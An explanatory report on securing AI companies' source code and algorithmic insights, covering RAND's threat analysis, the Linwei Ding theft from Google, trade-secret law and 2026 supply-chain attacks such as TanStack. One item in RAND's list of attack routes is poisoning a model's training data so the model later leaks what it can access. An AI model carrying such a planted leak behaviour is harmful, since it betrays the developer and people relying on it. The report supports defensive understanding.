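# Protecting the Source Code of AI Research Projects from Theft and Blackmail

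## What an AI project's code contains and who wants it

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and computers turn into working software. In an AI research project, it covers everything from cleaning the training data to running the finished model for customers. Leading AI companies keep most of their code private and treat it as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

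Private code leaks when an employee copies it before joining a rival, an intruder breaks into the service that stores it, or someone publishes it by mistake. Some thieves demand money not to release what they took, and a blackmailer may target a single employee who has access. Companies respond with access limits, monitoring and lawsuits. How well these measures work depends a good deal on what the code contains and how easily it can be taken, and some of the most valuable parts of AI code are easy to take because they are only a few lines long.

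### From raw text to a running model

Most leading developers show outsiders little of their code, so an open project is the easiest to describe. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Olmo 3, a family of language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write their own), along with the data and code. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the pieces by name. One program cleans the raw text, another deletes duplicate documents, and data recipes specify how much of each source to include.

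The pretraining code runs the expensive stage of training. It feeds the model up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. It also sets the model's internal layout, the size of each adjustment and how the work is divided among a thousand or so graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Post-training code turns the result into an assistant by training it on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Evaluation code scores each version on standard tests, and Olmo's includes a tool for finding test questions that also appear in the training data. Serving code runs the model for users and largely determines the cost of each answer.

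An AI project's code can be short. Simon Willison's *nanochat* describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that fits training, inference (running a trained model) and a web interface into around 8,000 lines. That code can produce a simple chatbot for about $100.

Developers keep their code in repositories, which also store its full history, usually on a service such as GitHub. The history can save a thief time by showing which experiments were abandoned. It can also contain credentials, the passwords, keys and access tokens that give access to other systems. If a programmer saves a key in a script and deletes it the next day, the key remains in the history. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a July 2026 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an earlier finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on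 GitHub contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a team that saves 200 changes a week would expose about one secret a week.

### Algorithmic insights

A rival would usually most want the know-how in these repositories, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They define these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system by making it more capable, cheaper or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and ideas the field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight), but it includes a company's own version of a public idea.

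They divide insights into three categories by the stage at which each applies. Training-time insights cover a model's architecture, its training algorithm, the selection of data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with model size, data and computing power. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's preferences between answers. Inference and deployment insights make a trained model run faster or answer better, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision. The categories overlap, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, appears under both post-training and inference.

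The RAND team relies on an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Much of that progress came from published work, so the figure is a poor measure of what secrecy protects. But at that rate, a developer one year ahead in its methods needs only about a third of the computing power to reach the same performance.

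### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight escapes. The first is size. A prompting trick can be explained in a sentence or two, whereas a complete custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, too much for anyone to memorize. Access means the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small team can keep an idea to itself for a while, but more people need to know it once engineers have to build it into a production system. The medium is wherever the insight is held, such as code, a design document, a slide for the leadership or a researcher's memory. An insight is often held in several of these at once, so locking the repository doesn't protect the other copies. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, while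 anyone could notice the idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering.

An insight is more attractive to a thief if it works across model families, chips and tasks than if it suits a single system. Its appeal also depends on how long others would take to discover it independently, which can be weeks or years.

The RAND team found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, rests on an attention mechanism so compact that workshop participants thought a similar insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In the talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of a task force on defending AI laboratories against states, likewise said that some algorithmic secrets are only a couple of lines of code and much harder to secure than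 weights. Larger code is harder to memorize or pass on in conversation, but its size doesn't protect it from being copied. Fifty thousand lines come to perhaps two megabytes, about the size of a phone photograph, so someone who can copy files can take them almost as easily as a few lines.

### Stolen code compared with stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, given enough GPUs, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND described such a theft as direct access to a developer's "crown jewels".

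Code is less immediately useful to a thief, who still has to train a model with it. The Olmo team published everything needed to rebuild its models, but Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A parameter is one learned number, and the largest models have trillions of them. A thief also needs the training data, which may well be stored elsewhere, and engineers who can keep such a run going, since even Olmo's schedule includes restarts after crashes.

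The thief avoids having to search for a recipe that works. Those 56 days mostly cover applying the team's best recipe once, without the research that could have lengthened the schedule. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Not all of that hardware was used to find one recipe, but the gap gives some idea of what a finished recipe could be worth to a competitor with its own chips.

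Stolen know-how can also stay useful longer than any one model, because a better training method improves every model that comes after it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. A thief who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each language model it trained from then on far more usable. Thieves who lack GPUs or skilled staff can sell the method to someone better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

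### How long the copying takes

A criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell internal repositories of the French AI company Mistral. The group claimed to have five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and serving models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed a break-in but denied that the thieves had reached its core repositories. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* put the number of repositories at around 450 and added that no public evidence yet confirmed they were authentic. Five gigabytes is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed size for an AI company's code.

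A connection of 100 megabits per second moves 12.5 megabytes each second, so five gigabytes take a little under seven minutes and one terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours. Some current models are larger. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 35 hours on the same connection.

If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, sending out the terabyte takes 93 days, which gives the defenders a fair chance of noticing. The repositories take eleven hours, so a thief could send them out overnight. A one-kilobyte recipe takes less than a hundredth of a second, and a thief could also steal it without using the network, by photographing the screen or memorizing it.

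In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Romeo Dean (2025) compared one kilobyte of secrets with two terabytes of weights a month. Dean put the ratio at around a million, but the two figures give two billion. Dean also assumed that about 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to a leading company's insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. That number is a guess, but even 100 would be a lot of people to watch.

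So slowing outgoing traffic protects weights far better than it protects code. It is also easier to do for weights, which can stay on a few well-guarded servers. Programmers have to read and edit code on their own machines, and a limit low enough to hinder a code thief would keep the programmers from working.

### Five levels of attacker

The 2024 RAND report sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The report on insights uses the same scale and pairs each level with a level of protection.

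| Level | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Large criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
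| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Foreign intelligence agencies, leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's researchers class insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, as OC3 even though they may have no budget. They do so because a robust defence against an insider costs about as much as one against a crime syndicate. The measures overlap only in part, however, so a company that has kept syndicates out may have done little to protect itself from a senior researcher with a grudge.

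Attackers' motives do not correspond to the levels. Criminals want code they can sell or hold for ransom, and a departing employee may want a better start elsewhere. A rival company wants to save years of work. For a state short of advanced chips, a method that halves the computing power a model needs is worth about as much as having twice as many chips.

### How RAND reached its findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which an attacker could acquire an insight, in nine categories. These range from running unauthorised code and stealing credentials to recruiting or threatening staff, breaking into buildings, and supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it trusts. The team carried 38 of the routes over from the work on weights and added six:

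- knowledge that former employees take with them
- elicitation, or drawing secrets out in friendly conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks what it has access to

All but the last can work through somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something, as one would expect of a target this small.

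The findings rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The participants used worksheets to judge whether an attacker at each level could succeed by each route and how well defences could stop it. The researchers pooled the yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five, then compared attack and defence scores to see where a proposed level of protection looked too weak or needlessly strong. They also conducted eight interviews and searched the literature. The experts thought several routes were feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. They worried most about attacks through people.

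These are informed opinions about what attackers could do, not measurements of how often thefts happen. The panel also leaned heavily towards security. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human-intelligence attacks, and the list of participants shows only one person with expertise in AI research. That seems too few for a study that depends so much on judging which techniques matter and how many colleagues need to know them. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers dividing information into compartments and contains no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the 20 panel members agreed about any one route. The list of routes, many of which come with a documented case, is better supported than their ranking.

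## Employees who copy code and leave, and what the law does about it

The experts on RAND's panel worried most about attacks through people. In what is probably the most common kind, an employee who already has access copies files to a personal account, talks to a rival or plans a start-up, resigns, and still has the files in the next job. Until the last step or two, this can look like ordinary work, because engineers open internal documents all day, many have personal cloud storage, and AI researchers change jobs often.

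Two older Silicon Valley cases followed this pattern. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020. Prosecutors told the court that he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, copied files before he left and consulted them while working for a China-based start-up. He was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

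### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI project began at Google in 2022. Google had hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer on the system that runs its AI data centres, and his job entitled him to read much of what he took. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the theft. An indictment contains only allegations, but a jury later convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

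On 21 May 2022, Ding began copying text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google ran data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs transfers out of a company's network. Prosecutors alleged that copying the text through Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection. A PDF made from pasted text probably lacked the original file's name and labels.

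He continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. That averages fewer than four documents and about 40 pages a day over those 346 days, which an engineer might well read in the course of work.

Press reports often give a lower figure of more than 500 files, which comes from the first charges in March 2024. The 2025 indictment gives more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors relied on 105 documents as trade secrets, and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the stolen secrets at more than 2,000 pages. Most of what Ding copied was therefore confidential material that prosecutors didn't try to prove was a trade secret.

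The secrets were mainly design documents and specifications for Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card. Someone could use them to build the infrastructure for training a large model, but they did not include a trained model.

In June 2022, about three weeks after the copying began, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors while still employed by Google. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds new companies, agreed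 to invest in return for a seven percent stake. In November, Ding sent colleagues a document that cited their experience with a Google platform of ten thousand processors and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding after he uploaded another, much smaller set of files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December, he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that belonged to Google. He didn't mention the files he had uploaded to the other account over the previous year. After signing the statement, and less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded those files to his own computer.

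On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned by email. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google cut off his access, searched his network activity records and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the first of which was more than 19 months old. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

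Google's investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building. On three days in early December, someone else had scanned his badge while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at the office. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the person was one of his former interns, who told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. The scans could easily have exposed Ding, because one of Google's automatic checks compares where an employee's badge is used with where the employee's account logs in, and alerts the security team if one person seems to be in two places. The prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether Ding set off that alert.

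Ding's trial in San Francisco lasted 11 days. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each of the seven categories of secret.

### What makes a trade secret

US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and other people can't readily work it out by proper means. Information in any form can qualify, including source code, design documents and records of failed experiments. Rivals may still discover the same thing independently or reverse-engineer a product they have bought. Owners don't register trade secrets, so a court usually decides whether something was one only after somebody has taken it.

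The two sides in a trade secret case often dispute whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, as they did at Ding's trial. Prosecutors cited Google's guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, logs of file transfers, security training, and an employment agreement in which Ding promised to keep no confidential documents after leaving. They also alleged that only employees who needed the secrets for their work could open them.

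Ding's lawyers disputed that last point. They told the jury that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). They also said that some documents had no confidentiality notice, that Google applied its labels inconsistently, and that some of the information was already public in patents.

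The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets, and they convicted Ding in every category. Loose internal access therefore doesn't automatically destroy a company's legal protection, although a different jury might have given more weight to the 160,000 figure. A company can also meet the legal standard and still be easy to steal from. The measures this jury accepted as reasonable had let an employee send out 1,255 documents without anyone stopping him.

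### Theft and economic espionage

Both offences in the Ding case come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They cover copying, sending or possessing a trade secret without permission, and neither requires proof that the thief used it. They differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known.

| | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets | Section 1831: economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent |
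| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner | Not an element |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Ding | Jury convicted on seven counts, and the judge let them stand | Jury convicted on seven counts, and the judge acquitted him on all of them |

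Section 1831 covers more kinds of benefit than section 1832, but the recipient is harder to prove. In an earlier ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria read "benefit" in section 1831 broadly, to include reputational, strategic or tactical gains as well as money, Courthouse News reported. Zhisuan was a private start-up, so an intention to help it met the benefit requirement of section 1832 but not that of section 1831. For section 1831, prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant the Chinese state to benefit, or knew that it would.

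The indictment gave several pieces of evidence for this. In November 2023, Ding circulated slides that cited China's national AI policies. In December, he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that pays people to bring research from abroad, and wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers.

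All of it dates from late 2023, but the charges covered copying between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. At an earlier stage, Chhabria thought the government had shown enough to support the charge but called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself through an opportunity that China offered, according to PYMNTS.

After the verdict, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June 2026, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, ruling that no rational jury could have been sure that, while he was copying, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had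 government ties. He thought the later evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The prosecutors had one act from the right months, Ding's download to his own computer in December 2023. At a hearing before the acquittal, they argued that it was part of the same continuing crime as the uploads. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a separate theft. Grant Fondo, Ding's lawyer, said a few sentences at trial would have fixed the problem. If so, prosecutors lost these counts partly because of how they framed the case, and they might do better in future cases by charging each later transfer separately.

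Better drafting would have fixed the dates but perhaps not the doubt about motive. People who copy files for personal advantage often do so long before they know who will pay for them, so evidence of a particular customer tends to come late. Ding also behaved more like a founder looking for money than a foreign agent. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), written by two lawyers, likewise says that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government.

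### The sentence and its aftermath

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution. The fine was $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* but $2,500 according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

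The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that Ding would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. Chhabria called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said he found it hard to accept a sentence without prison, given the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others. Still, the sentence is close to the eight months Kim received and far below the ten years the law allows for a single count.

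The money is also modest for this industry. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered Ding in 2022, excluding any bonus or shares. For a well-paid engineer, the lost career and, in Ding's case, possible removal from the United States are probably the heavier penalties.

The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage verdicts reinstated, which an appeals court could do without a second trial because a jury has already convicted Ding. He is also appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes.

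The US government has also acted outside the criminal courts. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of US trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI came from stolen secrets. The sanctions will hardly hurt Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct. They mainly affect MiraclePlus, an investor that backed him, and other investors may now ask more questions about where a founder's technology came from.

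### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Prosecutors bring few such cases, so companies usually have to sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue the person who took it in US federal court and, in some circumstances, anyone who later acquired it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Its allegations appear in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The company alleged that Li sold about $7 million of his shares, quit three days later and stole secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to the rival company OpenAI. It also claimed that he later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and conceded that he had tried to cover his tracks. This is xAI's account of events. OpenAI's reply, as Konduparty (2026) reports it, was that Li had never worked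 there and that it neither wanted nor possessed xAI's secrets.

A month later, xAI sued OpenAI itself. It accused OpenAI of a campaign to hire xAI's staff and obtain confidential information through them, and cited eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI alleged that two of them stole source code while already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but it didn't claim the recruiter had told them to.

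Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and gave xAI a chance to amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI's second attempt focused on Li, and Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

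At this stage of a case, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and considers whether they would amount to wrongdoing by the defendant. Lin therefore did not decide whether Li or anyone else took xAI's code. The claims against Li are in a separate case, which her rulings on OpenAI did not resolve.

In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that a former employer has to show that the new employer received and used its secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. The statute is slightly broader, because it also covers a company that acquires a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly.

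Either way, the former employer needs facts about what happened inside a rival company. Courts normally order a defendant to hand over internal documents only once a complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so an employer whose code has reached a competitor may be unable to prove it. But under a looser rule, any company could threaten a rival with years of litigation whenever several employees left to join it, and employees would find it harder to change jobs.

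### Europe and Britain

A 2016 European Union directive defines a trade secret in almost the same way, and British regulations adopted that definition in 2018. Both focus on civil remedies such as injunctions, damages and the destruction of copies, and the directive leaves criminal penalties to each member state. English courts have traditionally held that confidential information isn't property, so taking it isn't ordinary theft, though copying it may involve another offence, such as computer misuse.

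Britain's nearest counterpart to section 1831 is a trade-secrets offence in the National Security Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It applies where a person intends to benefit a foreign power, or where the copying is part of a course of conduct on a foreign power's behalf and the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it was. Similar wording might have eased the American prosecutors' trouble with dates, because it allows a court to look at the whole course of conduct. It wouldn't have helped them if Ding was working only for himself and his company.

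### What a researcher remembers

Ding's uploads left records that Google could search, but an employee who remembers information leaves no such records. If Dean's guess is right, about 1,000 people at a leading company could take its main insights with them in memory.

In principle, a former employee who writes out a trade secret from memory for a rival breaks the law. But people own the general skill and experience they gain at work, and that is hard to separate from trade secrets. Suppose a researcher learns at one laboratory that a certain way of mixing training data makes models worse at mathematics, and advises against it at the next. She may be using a trade secret or the ordinary judgement of someone who has trained many models. She may not know which, and her former employer is unlikely to hear about it.

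The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act bars judges from stopping someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows. Any conditions a judge puts on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret.

Many of the leading American AI companies are based in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids almost every non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor after leaving. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 state law has made such clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. California's courts have also rejected the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which some other American courts can block a move because the employee couldn't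 help using the old employer's secrets in the new job. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign and immediately start work for a direct competitor, provided they take no files with them.

### Agreements, exit interviews and paid leave

A confidentiality agreement gives an employer grounds to sue, helps show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and means the employee can't claim ignorance of the rules. The agreement does little to stop someone who has decided to break it. Ding had promised in writing to keep Google's information in strict confidence, take no copies when he left and do no conflicting outside work, but a jury convicted him of taking that information. In California the agreement must be fairly narrow, because courts there have refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would keep a person from working in their field.

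At an exit interview, the employer reminds departing employees of these duties, collects their devices and often asks them to sign a declaration that they have kept nothing back. This probably works best on people who have forgotten about an old laptop or a synced folder. Ding signed such a declaration on 8 December, and according to prosecutors it was false. A false declaration can still help later, as evidence that the signer knew the copying was wrong.

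Garden leave keeps departing employees on the payroll for some months, without work or access, before they can start their next job. British employers use it widely. It is one of the few measures that also reduce the value of what employees remember. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND relied on, the field's methods would improve by a factor of about 1.7 during six months of leave. Part of what the employees know would then be public or out of date, though an idea that nobody else had found would keep its value. In California, most employees can quit whenever they like, so paid leave delays their next job only for as long as they choose to stay on the payroll.

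### When the copying happens

Employers that check departing staff usually look at their last few weeks, and research supports this. CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a large collection of insider cases. Around 2011, its researchers reported that most insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within about 30 days of leaving. They advised companies to review a leaver's recent emails and file transfers.

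A check of the 30 days before Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 would have found the small upload of 2 December, which Google had already detected, but missed the main copying, which had ended 238 days before he resigned. Google's systems couldn't detect his final download because it went from a personal account to a personal computer.

One case doesn't disprove the pattern CERT found, but that pattern may partly reflect how companies look for theft. CERT could study only discovered thefts, and employers look hardest at people who are about to leave, so its files are less likely to include those who copied slowly, a year ahead. Searching everything a departing employee has transferred since joining would cover both early and late copying, as long as the company has kept its logs. Google had the records it needed, but by the prosecutors' account it searched Ding's full history only around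 29 December, three weeks after he had signed the deletion statement and three days after he had resigned.

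## How outsiders and accidents expose private code

Linwei Ding could copy Google's documents because his job let him open them. An outsider can get the same access by stealing an employee's credentials. Several companies lost private code this way in 2026. The thieves usually started with a programmer's laptop or a build machine, a computer that automatically tests and packages software whenever someone changes the code.

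### From an infected machine to a copied repository

Programmers install packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish on public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). One project may use hundreds, most of them indirectly, because packages depend on other packages. Many can run a script during installation with all the permissions of the person installing them. So an attacker who adds malicious code to a popular package can run it on the machine of everyone who installs that version.

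The malicious code searches a programmer's machine for credentials. One of the most useful is a GitHub token, a long string of characters that programming tools use instead of a password. Anyone who has the token can download every repository it covers. GitHub allows the downloads because programmers make the same requests all day, so the thief doesn't need to find a flaw in GitHub. Two-factor login usually doesn't help, since the programmer passed that check before GitHub issued the token.

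A thief copied about 170 private repositories from the French security company CrowdSec on 22 May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The thief used an access token for the GitHub account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec had kept the account open so that he could finish some work, and malware had infected his laptop. CrowdSec closed the account three days after the copying, without knowing that anything was wrong. The code appeared on an online forum on 16 September. CrowdSec found no record of the token in the logs it could check, and it needed GitHub's support staff to trace the token's history.

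GitHub lost code the same way that May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that an attacker took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor. GitHub said the attack did not affect the code that customers store on its platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026). The add-on had become malicious after someone hacked one of its developers. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) links that hack to the earlier attack that also reached CrowdSec. That attack began with a set of free tools for building websites.

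### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source packages for web applications. One of them, react-router, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026).

Tanner Linsley, a TanStack maintainer, explained how the attacker did this without stealing a maintainer's password, in a review reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and that morning the attacker proposed one. One of TanStack's automated tests ran the proposed code before any maintainer had reviewed it. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's automated jobs share to save time. The attacker then withdrew the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer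 accepted someone else's unrelated change, which started TanStack's release process. That process loaded the altered files, so the attacker's code ran on the machine that publishes TanStack's packages.

npm has a safeguard against impostors called trusted publishing. A project registers its release process with npm, and each time the process runs it receives a token that is valid only briefly. npm also attaches a signed statement, known as provenance, that identifies the repository and the process that built the package. Many firms rely on this as proof that a package is genuine. It does stop a thief who has a maintainer's password and uploads a fake from another computer.

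The attacker's code read the short-lived token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) explains that the packages appeared on npm as legitimate releases with valid signatures. The signed provenance statements were true, because the packages did come out of TanStack's release process. Provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its code is safe, so checking it before installing would not have kept the malware out.

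The malware also found packages its victims maintained and republished them with a copy of itself inside. The wider campaign reached more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, the group that later offered Mistral's code for sale.

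An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last malicious version appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own. Linsley thought the project was lucky that the malware broke some of its tests, which drew attention. He wrote that a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package once other packages depend on it, so for most of the packages the maintainers had to mark them as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove them.

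### What OpenAI lost

The attack infected two OpenAI employees' machines. OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) two days later, on 13 May. The company said the attackers had entered a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open, and had taken "limited credential material" but no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data, production systems or its intellectual property, or altered its software.

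The affected repositories also held OpenAI's signing certificates, which phones and computers use to confirm that an app comes from the company. A thief with a certificate could try to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no sign of this, but it replaced the certificates and told all Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June. It also isolated the infected machines, ended the employees' login sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm.

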